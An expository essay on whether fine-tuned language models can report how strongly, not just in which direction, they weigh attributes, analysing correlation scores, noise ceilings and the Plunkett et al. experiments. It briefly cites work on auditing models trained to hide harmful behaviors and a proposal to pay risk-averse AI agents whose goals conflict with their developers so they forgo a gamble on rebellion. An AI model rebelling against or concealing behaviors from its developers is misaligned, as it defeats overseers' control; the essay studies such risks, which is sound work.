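# How precisely language models report the strength of their learned preferences

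## What it means to report the strength of a preference

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it further. In the process, it picks up tendencies that nobody specified, such as favoring one kind of answer, avoiding certain risks or picking one product over another. A *learned preference* is a tendency, acquired in this way, to choose some options over others. The term doesn't imply that the model wants anything. An observer can establish a learned preference from the model's choices alone, much as an economist infers what a shopper values from their purchases.

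One can also ask the model, and its answer is a self-report. Reliable self-reports would help auditors. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that further training can give a model behaviors that are unexpected, deliberately harmful or hard to detect, and that checking for them would be far easier if the model could describe them itself. But a description can be accurate without saying how strong a preference is. A model that leans slightly toward risk and one that leans heavily toward it might both correctly answer "risk-seeking".

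### Learning a preference from examples

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the experimenters want. The training procedure compares the model's prediction with that answer and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the answer more probable. After many adjustments, the model also behaves differently on new prompts.

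Suppose the examples are choices between apartments. Each prompt lists the noise level, monthly rent and floor area of two apartments, and the answer is a single letter, A or B. The experimenters choose a rule in which noise counts heavily against an apartment, rent counts half as much against it, and floor area counts a little in its favor. They use the rule to work out every answer but leave it out of the training material, so no example contains a statement such as "noise matters more than rent".

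The examples still determine the rule. Suppose noise ranges from 30 to 70 decibels, rent ranges from $1,000 to $3,000 a month, and noise counts twice as much as rent when each moves across its whole range. A reduction of 10 decibels is then worth $1,000 a month. Two examples could each compare apartments that have the same floor area but differ in noise by 10 decibels. In the first, the quieter apartment costs $800 more and is the right answer. In the second, it costs $1,200 more and is the wrong answer. Many rules fit either example alone, but only rules that value 10 decibels at between $800 and $1,200 fit both, and further examples narrow that range. A model that gets new cases right must weigh noise against rent in roughly the intended ratio.

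The model may not be able to put that ratio into words, since it was trained only to answer with a letter. The idea that it might comes from earlier work on facts about the world. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and various known cities, and the model could afterwards state that the city was Paris. They also trained models on the outcomes of single coin flips and then asked how likely the coin was to land heads. The coin experiment is closer to the apartments case because the answer is a quantity that no single flip contains. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, meaning that the evidence is scattered through the training examples and none of it appears in the conversation where the question is asked. They also found it unreliable, particularly in smaller models that had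 to learn complex structures.

Jan Betley and colleagues then applied the method to the model itself. They fine-tuned models on risk-seeking decisions and asked them to describe their own predisposition, as Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) also asked the models for numbers, using choices much like the apartment example.

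### Naming, direction and strength

An *attribute weight* is a signed number that represents how much one feature of an option counts for or against it. The rule for apartments might give noise a weight of −100, rent −50 and floor area +20. The sign is the direction of the preference and the size is its strength. This strength is relative, so a weight of −100 means little unless one also knows the other weights and the range over which each feature varies.

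When someone asks the model what drove its choice of apartment, the least informative correct answer only names the attribute it cared about, such as noise. Freedman and Toni (2026) ask a similar question in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, where models pick one of two options and name the single most important attribute. Their options are things like medicines described by efficacy and safety, so it is obvious which way each attribute counts. This is not obvious for apartments chosen by an arbitrary rule, because a model could care a great deal about noise and seek it out.

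A better answer also gives the direction, by saying that the model dislikes noise. If the model gives the correct direction for every attribute but doesn't indicate how strong its preferences are, it has given a *direction-only report*. Describing one's attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking" is also a direction-only report.

The fullest answer gives the strength, for example, that noise counts twice as much as price. An essay called *Introspection in LLMs* makes the same distinction between a model that can report "I prefer X" and one that can report "I have a strong preference for X". Plunkett's group asks for strength directly, as a number from −100 to 100 for each attribute. But a model can give a number without conveying strength, as the invented figures below illustrate.

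| Attribute | Target weight | Behavioral weight | A report that conveys strength | A direction-only report in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −100 | −100 | −90 | −80 |
| Rent | −50 | −45 | −50 | −80 |
| Floor area | +20 | +25 | +15 | +80 |

*Target weights* are the weights the experimenters used to generate the training choices. Training rarely reproduces them exactly, so the experimenters give the fine-tuned model a fresh set of choices and use its answers to estimate the weights it now follows. These are its *behavioral weights*, which some papers call learned weights. *Reported weights* are the weights the model states when asked. Both reports in the table have every sign right, but someone who relied on the one in the last column would expect the model to give up as much for cheap rent as for quiet, and would misjudge many of its choices.

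A report should be judged against what the model does, not what its trainers intended. *Faithfulness* is therefore the correlation between reported weights and behavioral weights, or how closely the two rise and fall together. Experimenters estimate the behavioral weights from a limited number of choices, so those weights contain some error, and even a perfect report would not match them exactly. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation a perfect report could reach given that error. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) explain in *Strangers to Themselves* that without the noise ceiling, a low correlation could mean either that the report is poor or that there was nothing stable to predict.

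### Why choices and reports stay in separate conversations

A model can draw on everything in its context window, which is the text of the current conversation. If that text included the model's last twenty choices, the model could use them to report that it had picked the quiet apartment nearly every time. Anyone else with the same transcript could report this too.

Plunkett and his co-authors therefore put every choice and every report in a fresh conversation, as do Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. Their prompt for a report is almost exactly like the prompt for a choice. They present two options and a character for whom the model is to decide, then ask how heavily the model weighted each attribute and tell it not to give the decision. This is meant to put the model in the position of deciding without leaving a decision in the text for it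 to examine. The experimenters repeat the question in several conversations and average the replies, which gives a steadier estimate than any single reply.

The separation rules out little besides a model reading its own transcript. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers and checked the predictions in separate conversations. In *Looking Inward*, they note that a model could silently work out the answer it would give and then describe it, which they call self-simulation. This would help less with reporting weights, because one silent choice between apartments gives only the letter of the chosen apartment, which doesn't show that noise counts double. The model might instead recall its training examples and work out the rule when asked. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues think this unlikely in their own tasks, because models did worse when given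 the examples in the conversation than after fine-tuning on them, so the learning probably happened during training.

### Three ways a report can be right

A model can report its preferences accurately by relying on common sense. Most people dislike noise and high rent, and a model trained on human writing can report those preferences without any access to how it chooses apartments itself. If its choices follow ordinary taste, the report will be right. Plunkett's group guard against this by drawing the target weights at random, so that a character is as likely to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings. But if the fine-tuning only partly succeeds, some ordinary taste survives in the choices, and a commonsense guess will match that part. So they also put the question to the original model, which was not trained on those choices, and check how well its guesses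 fit.

A model's report can also be accurate because the model knows about AI models in general. Language models are trained on plenty of text about language models. A model asked how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back may therefore give a fair estimate of what AI assistants tend to do, and that estimate will often fit its own behavior too. Blandfort and Pawar test for this by asking the same question about "you" and about "capable AI agents in general". If the general version predicts the model's behavior equally well, the answer about "you" shows no special knowledge of that model. Binder and colleagues use a more demanding comparison. They train a second model on records of the first one's behavior and test whether the first still predicts itself better. General knowledge doesn't help a model report randomly chosen weights for apartment features, since AI systems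 in general have no consistent preference about ceiling height. General knowledge is much harder to rule out as an explanation when an existing model has not been given an arbitrary preference.

Even when a report draws on knowledge of this particular model, its accuracy doesn't show where it came from. Fine-tuning on apartment choices might both make the model avoid noise and store a description such as "I avoid noise" somewhere in the network. That description would be *cached self-knowledge*, a stored description of one's own preferences that comes from the same training as the preferences and is not read from the decision process. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) offers a human comparison. Someone who has read a popular psychology book may correctly guess that they are judging how common something is by how easily examples come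 to mind, because they know that people generally do this, without having noticed themselves doing it.

*Introspection*, by contrast, is an accurate report that is caused by the internal process it describes. Atkinson and colleagues use the word this way, requiring a report to have both faithfulness and "grounding", which means that it arises from the process itself. Other definitions are stricter. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) also requires the model's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) requires evidence that the model represents its own internal states as internal states, in addition to using them. The weaker definition is enough to show that accuracy, strength and cause are separate questions.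 A model could state the two-to-one ratio of noise to rent exactly by reciting a stored fact, or it could draw on the decision process itself and report only the direction of the preference.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on examples of correct reports. This is *self-report training*. Plunkett's group call it introspection training, but take no position on whether the model introspects.

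The cause of a report matters most when conditions change. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot supply a description for every one, whereas a report that depends on the process at work could in principle change with it.

### Why strength matters to someone who relies on a report

A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is worth $50 on average. An agent with a slight taste for risk might turn down a sure $50 for the flip but accept a sure $60. An agent with a strong taste for risk might turn down a sure $90, giving up $40 on average each time. Both are risk-seeking, so a report that gave only the direction of their preference would describe them identically, despite the difference in how much they lose.

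The same holds for caution. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) want an agent that takes a sure $40 over that coin flip but takes the flip over a sure $5. Their reason is a proposal for handling AI agents whose goals conflict with those of their developers. Under this proposal, people could afford to pay a sufficiently risk-averse agent to cooperate, because it would prefer a modest certain payment to a gamble on rebellion. An agent with too little aversion would still prefer the gamble, and one with too much would pass up plainly good bets in its ordinary work, but both could truthfully report "I am risk-averse", as could the agent they want.

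The problem also arises in medicine. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that suggests a diagnosis and, when questioned, reports that the user's own suggestion influenced it. A doctor would need to know how much, because the influence is a minor flaw if it only decided between two equally likely conditions, but the diagnosis is worthless if the suggestion outweighed the clinical evidence.

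## What a correlation between reported and actual weights can show

Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights a model reports and its behavioral weights, which experimenters infer from a series of single-letter answers.

### Estimating weights from choices

Plunkett and colleagues and Atkinson and colleagues start from the same linear rule. It puts every attribute on a common scale, where *z* is 0 at the bottom of the attribute's range and 1 at the top. It then multiplies each *z* by the attribute's weight *w* and adds up the results:

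U = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + w₅z₅

The chooser takes the option with the higher total, or utility, U. Suppose, as before, that noise runs from 30 to 70 decibels and has a weight of −100, while rent runs from $1,000 to $3,000 and has a weight of −50. An apartment with 40 decibels of noise at $2,400 has *z* values of 0.25 and 0.7, so its utility is −25 − 35 = −60. One with 60 decibels at $1,600 has *z* values of 0.75 and 0.3 and a utility of −90, so the chooser takes the quieter apartment.

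*Logistic regression* works backward from the choices to the weights. For each pair of options, the experimenters calculate the normalized difference *d* on every attribute, which is option A's value minus option B's, divided by the attribute's range. If the quieter apartment is option A, *d* is −0.5 for noise and +0.4 for rent. The regression assumes that the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅

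and finds the coefficients *b* that make the observed choices most probable. When *s* is 0, the two options are equally likely. When it is 1, the chooser picks A 73% of the time, and when it is 2, 88% of the time. The fitted coefficients are the behavioral weights.

Plunkett's team fits the five coefficients to 50 new choices for each character. Atkinson's team uses only 16, but gets more information from each by recording the probabilities the model gave to answers A and B. A choice made with 98% probability is stronger evidence of the model's preferences than one made with 52%. The team enters every choice in the regression twice, once as A and once as B, and counts each entry in proportion to its probability.

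The linear rule is an assumption about how the chooser decides, and people often decide differently. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that only 40% of people weighed and added up the attributes when making 100 choices between homes or between movies. The rest took shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they considered. A model fine-tuned on answers from a linear rule is more likely to follow one, but it could also settle on a shortcut that gives the right answer most of the time.

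### Why choices reveal only ratios

If every weight in the apartment example doubles, the utilities become −120 and −180, and the chooser still picks the quieter apartment. Doubling the weights doubles the gap between any two options' utilities but keeps its sign, and a choice made without randomness depends only on that sign. Weights *w* and 2*w* therefore produce exactly the same choices. These choices can show that noise counts twice as much as rent, but not that the weights are −100 and −50 rather than −10 and −5.

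A noisy chooser's choices become more consistent when its weights are larger or its noise is smaller, so their consistency doesn't get around this problem. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* (Kuchelmeister and van de Geer, 2024) treats signal and noise as a single quantity, their ratio, because they can't be separated using any data. The overall size of the fitted coefficients therefore measures how consistent the choices are, and only the ratios between coefficients show what the chooser cares about.

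The overall size is also harder to estimate. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer explain that logistic regression tends to exaggerate it when there are few observations. If some set of weights accounts for every choice, there is no finite estimate, because scaling those weights up always improves the fit. A model that chooses consistently can easily produce such data in 16 or 50 choices. Plunkett and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming in advance that each coefficient is probably close to zero. Atkinson and colleagues penalize large coefficients and then rescale each character's weights so that the largest is 100.

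Atkinson's team calculates a separate correlation for each character's five weights and averages the results, while Plunkett's team calculates one correlation across the weights of all 100 characters. If the model chooses erratically for a character, that character contributes small behavioral weights to the pooled correlation, whatever the ratios between them. The model also can't learn from the training choices whether a character's target weights are all large or all small, but this matters little. If each character's five weights are drawn uniformly from −100 to 100, weights with the correct ratios but with the largest set to 100 would still correlate with the original targets at about 0.99.

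### What the usual scores leave out

The *Pearson correlation*, r, measures how closely two lists follow a straight line when plotted against each other. To calculate it, one subtracts each list's average from its entries, multiplies the paired results and adds up the products. Dividing that total by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squared adjusted entries gives a number between −1 and 1. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between reported and behavioral weights. *Signed bias* is the average of the reported weight minus the behavioral weight, so a negative value means that the reports are too low on average. Blandfort and Pawar use all three scores, but for predictions of how often a model behaves in some way, not for weights.

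The following example has invented behavioral weights of 80, −20, 50, −90 and 10.

| Report | Stated weights | r | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 50, −50, 50, −50, 50 | 0.85 | 28 | +4 |
| Every weight halved | 40, −10, 25, −45, 5 | 1.00 | 25 | −3 |
| Halved, then 20 added | 60, 10, 45, −25, 25 | 1.00 | 27 | +17 |

Multiplying every reported weight by the same positive number doesn't change Pearson's r. This is useful here because choices determine only the ratios between weights, and the halved report has every ratio right. But adding a constant to every reported weight doesn't change r either, so r can miss serious errors. The last report has a perfect correlation, yet it gives the second attribute a positive weight although its actual weight is negative.

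Mean absolute error does depend on the overall scale. By this measure, the halved report is only slightly better than the direction-only one, even though the halved report would predict every choice correctly. The comparison is fairer if we first rescale both lists so that the largest weight in each has an absolute value of 100. The halved report then has an error of 0 and the direction-only report an error of 44.

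Signed bias can hide a consistent understatement of strength. The halved report gives every preference half its actual strength, but its bias is only −3, because halving lowers the positive weights and raises the negative ones. Signed bias works better for quantities that can't be negative, such as rates. For weights, one can ignore the signs and compare average sizes, which gives −25 for the halved report. The direction-only report gets 0 on that measure because its sizes are right on average, even though they are wrong for four of the five attributes.

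### How high a direction-only report can score

The direction-only report's correlation of 0.85 is typical for weights chosen the way Plunkett and colleagues chose their targets, which were equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100. The benchmark below is calculated by assuming that behavioral weights have the same distribution.

Suppose a report gives +c for every positive weight and −c for every negative one. Both lists then average zero over many weights, so the correlation is the average product of the paired entries divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Each product is c times the size of the weight. The average size is 50, so the average product is 50c. The report has a standard deviation of c, and the weights have one of 100/√3, or 57.7. Therefore

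r = 50c / (57.7c) ≈ 0.87

The value of c cancels out. A model could state 5 or 95 for everything and score 0.87 without conveying anything about strength.

Now suppose that a share *e* of the signs is wrong, and that mistakes are equally likely for large and small weights. Each mistake turns a positive product into a negative one, which gives

r = 0.87 × (1 − 2e)

Plunkett and colleagues observed correlations of 0.54 in one model before self-report training and about 0.75 after it. If mistakes were equally common for weights of all sizes, a direction-only report would reach 0.54 with about 19% of its signs wrong and 0.75 with about 7% wrong. Mistakes are probably more common for small weights, where the direction is harder to learn, and those mistakes lower the correlation less. If all of them fell on the smallest weights, the formula would become r = 0.87 × (1 − 2e²), where e is the fraction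 of signs that are wrong. A direction-only report could then reach 0.54 with 43% of its signs wrong, or 0.75 with 26% wrong.

Even when the reported weights vary, a high correlation doesn't prove that they track the strength of the preferences. Suppose a report gets every sign right, but its sizes are random numbers between 0 and 100, unrelated to the real sizes. The average product is 50 × 50 = 2,500, and both lists have a standard deviation of 57.7, so the correlation is 2,500/3,333, or 0.75. On a scatter plot, this report would look like a somewhat noisy account of strength.

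However, a moderate correlation doesn't show that the reports contain no information about strength. If we ignore the limits of the scale, a report made up of the true weights plus random errors with a standard deviation of about 90 points would also have a correlation of 0.54. A correlation of 0.54 or 0.75 alone isn't enough to distinguish a poor report of strength from a good report of direction.

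The benchmark changes with the distribution of the weights. When positive and negative weights balance out, it equals the average absolute weight divided by the standard deviation of the weights. For weights that follow a bell curve, with many near zero, it is 0.80. It can be far from 0.87 for a single character with five weights. For weights of 100, −5, 10, −10 and 5, a direction-only report has a correlation of 0.55, because it gives the four small weights the same size as the large one. If all five weights have the same sign, which happens for one character in 16, the report is the same number five times, so the correlation is undefined.

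At the other extreme, the benchmark is 1 when all the weights are the same size, because there are then no differences in strength for a direction-only report to leave out. The fine-tuned models could have learned weights like these. To check that training had worked, Plunkett and colleagues correlated the models' behavioral weights with the target weights and found 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that had learned only the directions, and counted every attribute equally, would be expected to score about 0.87. The models may well have learned more than that, since errors in estimating behavioral weights would lower the figures. But the check doesn't establish that they acquired the graded preferences they were later asked to report.

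### Tests that could detect strength

The simplest test is to drop the signs and correlate the reported sizes with the behavioral sizes. A report that gives only directions can't show a correlation, because its sizes don't vary, and a report with random sizes would show a positive one only by chance. A report could pass with its signs wrong, so the share of correct signs has to appear next to the result. Rescaling each character's weights first is also safer, because a pooled test could otherwise pick up differences in how consistently the model chooses for different characters.

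Another approach is to test whether reported weights rise with behavioral weights among attributes with positive behavioral weights, then do the same for the negative ones. Wrong signs can make this test misleading. If a model tends to report small positive weights as −50 and large ones as +50, the correlation among positive weights will be well above zero, even though the reports convey only direction. Restricting the test to attributes whose reported sign is correct removes this effect.

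Even a good report of strength will have a lower correlation among only positive or only negative weights than among all the weights, because each sign covers only half the range. For example, if a report consists of the true weights plus random errors with a standard deviation of 40 points, its correlation is 0.82 across the full range but 0.59 among positive weights. A result of 0.59 within one sign would therefore be respectable, and the useful comparison is with zero.

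One can also replace each reported weight with its sign and recalculate the correlation. For the behavioral weights in the table above, a report of 90, −30, 40, −70 and 20 has a correlation of 0.98. Keeping only the signs lowers it to 0.85, so the reported sizes contained some information about the actual sizes. For the report with correct signs and random sizes, the same change would raise the correlation from 0.75 to 0.87, which would be strong evidence that the sizes were noise.

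All of these tests should use single replies as well as averages. Plunkett and colleagues average ten replies for each character and Atkinson and colleagues average 24, and averaging can produce gradations that are absent from the single replies. Suppose a model answers only +80 or −80. If it gives +80 nine times out of ten for an attribute with a large weight, the average is 64. If it gives +80 six times out of ten for an attribute with a small weight, the average is 16. The averages reflect strength because the model is less consistent about weak preferences, but someone who asked once would learn only the direction. An auditor who can ask many times could still use the averages.

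A more practical test is to predict choices from the reported weights. Suppose option A is ahead of option B by half the range on the first attribute, but behind by 0.3 of the range on the third and 0.4 on the fifth. Using the behavioral weights in the table, A scores higher by 40 − 15 − 4 = 21. Using the direction-only report, B scores higher by 10. If differences between options follow a bell curve, the direction-only report would predict roughly 18% of choices wrongly across many pairs. The halved report would predict none wrongly, so its difference in scale doesn't affect this test.

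In a similar comparison for people, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of school choice, estimates that 17.6% of 2,996 decisions would have been different if participants had followed their stated weights instead of the weights their choices revealed. A figure like this also needs a direction-only comparison. In the invented example, knowing only the directions produces almost the same rate of disagreement.

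Morris and colleagues asked about strength and direction separately. Participants rated how much they had cared about each of nine attributes of a home, from not at all to completely, and answered other questions about whether they wanted more or less of it. In the first study of homes, the average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80. However, around half of the participants had relied on a single attribute, and naming it was enough for a correlation near 1. Without these people, the average was 0.75. It was 0.71 when the researchers kept only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, so that knowing which ones had been ignored couldn't help. The weights in this analysis still ran from −1 to 1, so direction could have contributed to the result, but the same analysis could be useful for language models, particularly if it dropped the signs.

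### Measurement error and the noise ceiling

Random error in either list pulls a correlation toward zero. The size of this effect depends on each list's *reliability*, the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not error. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, discuss a classic formula by the psychologist Charles Spearman for undoing this effect, known as attenuation. Turned around to show what an experimenter should expect to observe, it reads

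observed r = true r × √(reliability of list 1 × reliability of list 2)

Suppose the true correlation between reported and behavioral weights is 0.90, and the reliability is 0.64 for the reported weights and 0.81 for the behavioral weights. The observed correlation will then be 0.90 × √(0.64 × 0.81), or about 0.65. The drop can be much larger. In a simulation that Rouder and colleagues based on typical psychology experiments, a true correlation of 0.78 shrank to 0.33.

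Dividing an observed correlation by that square root gives an estimate of the true one, but the estimate can be poor. When Rouder's team simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. They also point out that adding participants reduces the random scatter in the result but not the attenuation. Only more trials per person reduce that downward bias. For language models, a test choice corresponds to a trial and a character to a participant, so an experiment with 100 characters and few choices for each could produce a precise estimate of the correlation that is still much too low.

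The noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect report could reach, follows from the same formula. A perfect report contains no error, so the ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the behavioral weights. If that reliability is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.90, and an observed correlation of 0.54 is 60% of the ceiling.

Experimenters can estimate the reliability by splitting a model's choices into two halves, fitting the weights separately to each and correlating the results. Each half contains less data than the full set, so this underestimates the full set's reliability, but a standard correction exists. Blandfort and Pawar, who apply noise ceilings to existing models, simulate repeated measurements instead. They discard any case with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71, because below that level error accounts for more of the variation than real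 differences do.

Measurement error also lowers the score of a direction-only report. If the behavioral weights have a reliability of 0.75, the ceiling is 0.87, and a direction-only report with no mistakes will score about 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.75 could therefore come from a model that reports every direction correctly but no strengths.

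## Models asked for the random attribute weights they were trained on

The correlation of 0.54 comes from the first experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. They trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on a large set of arbitrary preferences and asked the models to report those preferences as numbers. The answers were much better than guesses. But the researchers scored the reports by correlation alone, so it is harder to tell whether the models reported the strength of the preferences or only their direction.

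### Giving a model 500 arbitrary weights

The experiment needed preferences that nobody could guess. The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100 characters, a kind of decision for each character and five numerical attributes for each decision, then lightly edited the results by hand. Macbeth always chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. They then drew five random target weights between −100 and 100 for each character, 500 in all.

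The prompt for a choice tells the model that its job is to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of different people or characters. It then asks the model to imagine that it is Bourne, describes two vacuum systems and allows only A or B as an answer. In one example from the paper, system B has much stronger suction (926 air watts against 597) and is slightly quieter, while system A holds more dirt, has a longer hose and filters a little better. A sensible buyer could choose either, but during training the right answer depended only on the random weights, which might make Bourne prefer weaker suction, more noise and a shorter hose.

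The researchers generated 50 choices for each character, 5,000 examples in total, and fine-tuned both models on the same set. They kept OpenAI's default settings, so each model went through the examples three times.

Each model was then tested on what it had learned by making 50 new choices for every character, each in a separate conversation. The sampling temperature was 0, so the model gave its most probable answer instead of a randomly sampled one. Logistic regression on these 5,000 choices produced 500 behavioral weights.

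The prompt for a report differs from the prompt for a decision only in its opening instruction, which asks for the weights instead. The model has to reply with the five attribute names and a number from −100 to 100 for each. The wording is slightly odd because it refers in the past tense to a decision that the model has not written down. The researchers made ten such requests for each character, dropped replies that left out an attribute or included a made-up one, and averaged the rest.

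### How well the reports matched the choices

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights and behavioral weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and behavioral weights | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
| The untrained model's reports and the trained model's behavioral weights | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% highest-density intervals. Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, each correlation has a 95% probability of lying inside its interval.

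The top row shows that the fine-tuning largely worked. The middle row shows how faithful the reports are. Squaring those correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the reports accounts for about 29% of the variation in GPT-4o's behavioral weights and 25% in GPT-4o-mini's. The intervals overlap too much to say that one model reports better than the other.

If the differences between options follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reported weights would correctly predict about two in three of its choices between random pairs of options. The same is true for GPT-4o-mini. The untrained GPT-4o's reports would be right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

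The intervals are narrow because each model had 500 attribute weights to report, but they don't account for how much the accuracy of the reports might change if the model were fine-tuned again with different characters or more examples. That change could be large. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the design on open-weight models and found large differences in faithfulness between two stages of a single training run, although the choices improved only modestly. It is therefore safer to treat 0.54 as a result for one fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o than as a measure of how well GPT-4o can describe itself.

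### What the controls rule out

The researchers drew the weights at random, so the models couldn't have inferred them from common sense or from knowledge of characters such as Macbeth. The models also couldn't have copied the weights from a text, because the weights didn't appear in the fine-tuning examples or in any earlier training data.

Common sense could still help a model report any ordinary preferences that survived the fine-tuning. GPT-4o's behavioral weights correlate with the targets at 0.84, which leaves about 29% of their variation unexplained, though some of that is measurement error.

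The untrained models' reports, in the bottom row of the table, are a check on this. For GPT-4o, the interval just excludes zero, so a trace of ordinary taste may have survived, but it accounts for only 1% of the variation. GPT-4o-mini shows no sign of it. In the paper's third experiment, the fine-tuned models reported their ordinary tastes nearly as well as their random preferences, so the near-zero results seem unlikely to be due only to models being unable to express ordinary tastes in this format.

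Each report is made in a separate conversation, so the model can't look back over its choices and summarize them. Singh and colleagues, who doubt much of the evidence that language models introspect, say the experiment has "strong controls against input-driven inference", meaning inference from the text in the model's context. The accuracy of the reports must therefore come, directly or indirectly, from the 5,000 one-letter answers used in fine-tuning.

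These controls leave open one way to produce the reports that the paper doesn't discuss. Every request for a report shows the model two options. The model could silently pick one and then justify the pick, giving positive weights to the attributes the chosen option has more of and negative weights to those it has less of. People often rationalize their decisions this way. Doing so would take no knowledge of the weights beyond what the model needs to choose.

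If the options are random and the model credits each attribute in proportion to the gap between the two options, a single report made this way would have a correlation of only about 0.35 with the weights. An average of ten such reports would reach about 0.75, because ten choices contain a fair amount of information about five weights, just as the 50 choices in the regression do. The average would even partly reflect the sizes of the weights, because the winner is more often ahead on an attribute with a large weight than on one with a small weight. So a model that had no introspective access to its attribute weights, and imperfectly rationalized one silent choice at a time, could produce a correlation of 0.54.

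An easy way to check whether the model is rationalizing is to change which two vacuum systems are in the prompt. Bourne's numbers should swing with the options if it is, and stay the same if the model is reporting stable weights. The correlation for single replies would also be informative, but the paper gives only the correlation for averages. Repeating the experiment on open models gave some evidence against rationalization, since a model that justifies silent choices should report well as soon as it chooses well, and those models did not. Plunkett and colleagues also raise a quite different possibility, that fine-tuning left the models with a stored description of the preferences.

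### Why the result doesn't settle the question of strength

Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the models can describe accurately and quantitatively how they decide. But a report that gave only the sign of each weight, and got every sign right, would correlate at about 0.87 with weights drawn this way, far above what either model achieved. It would also predict about five choices in six, compared with two in three for the models' actual reports.

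If mistakes were spread evenly over large and small weights, a report giving only the direction of each weight would match GPT-4o's score with about 19% of its signs wrong, and GPT-4o-mini's with about 21%. Using the ends of the intervals gives 14% to 23% for GPT-4o and 16% to 26% for GPT-4o-mini. A model could therefore score as well as these did by reporting the correct direction for about four of a character's five attributes, with no information about how much any of them mattered.

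Measurement error can explain only part of the shortfall. Random error in the behavioral weights would lower their correlation with the targets, so the noise ceiling is at least 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Dividing the observed correlations by these minimums gives corrected values of at most 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. Even a correlation of 0.64 could be explained by reports that gave only the direction of each weight and got 13% of the signs wrong.

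So would a report that conveys strength with a lot of random error. The share of correct signs and the correlation between the sizes of the reported and behavioral weights could distinguish the two, but the paper gives neither. It plots every reported weight against the corresponding behavioral weight, but the only number it gives with the plot is the correlation between them.

The researchers have released their code and data, so it should be possible to calculate the missing figures without training another model. The experiment is good evidence that a model can say something true about preferences it learned only from examples, but it is still unclear whether the model can also report how strong those preferences are.

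### How well people report their own weights

Plunkett and colleagues say the highest correlation observed between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80. They compare this with the correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 their models reached after self-report training, not with the 0.54 and 0.50 from before it. The figure for people comes from Morris and colleagues, and Morris is an author of both papers.

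In those experiments, people from across the United States reported their weights after making 100 choices between homes or movies with nine attributes. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

A second study of homes in the same paper found 0.86, higher than the first study's average of 0.80. Unlike the first, it generated a new set of choices for each participant, and it asked about direction more clearly because people had found the original questions confusing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better reports of direction rather than strength.

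For movies, the average was only 0.57, close to GPT-4o's 0.54. These choices had a small real consequence, because participants had to watch the trailer for one of the movies they had picked. Only 15% of participants relied on a single attribute, such as the plot, compared with around half in the studies of homes. Without that 15%, the average for movies was 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also calculated the gap between reported and fitted weights, which the paper on language models doesn't include. Converted to a scale from −100 to 100, the average gap was 12 or 13 points for homes and 21 for movies.

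These results surprised experts. When the team described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to guess the average correlation, the mean guess was 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three people. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with a mean of 0.32.

Their pessimism reflects older research. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, trace it to a well-known series of studies from 1977, in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people couldn't accurately report what had influenced decisions such as which socks to buy. Other early researchers asked people for numerical weights and compared them with weights from a regression, much as the language model experiments do now. But according to Cash and Oppenheimer, their simple methods gave noisy estimates of how people had decided. Morris and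 colleagues add that these researchers wrongly assumed that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes, and that they mostly studied small groups of undergraduates. Poor methods may explain some of the low scores, but people may also be worse at noticing an influence when it isn't listed for them in a table of attributes.

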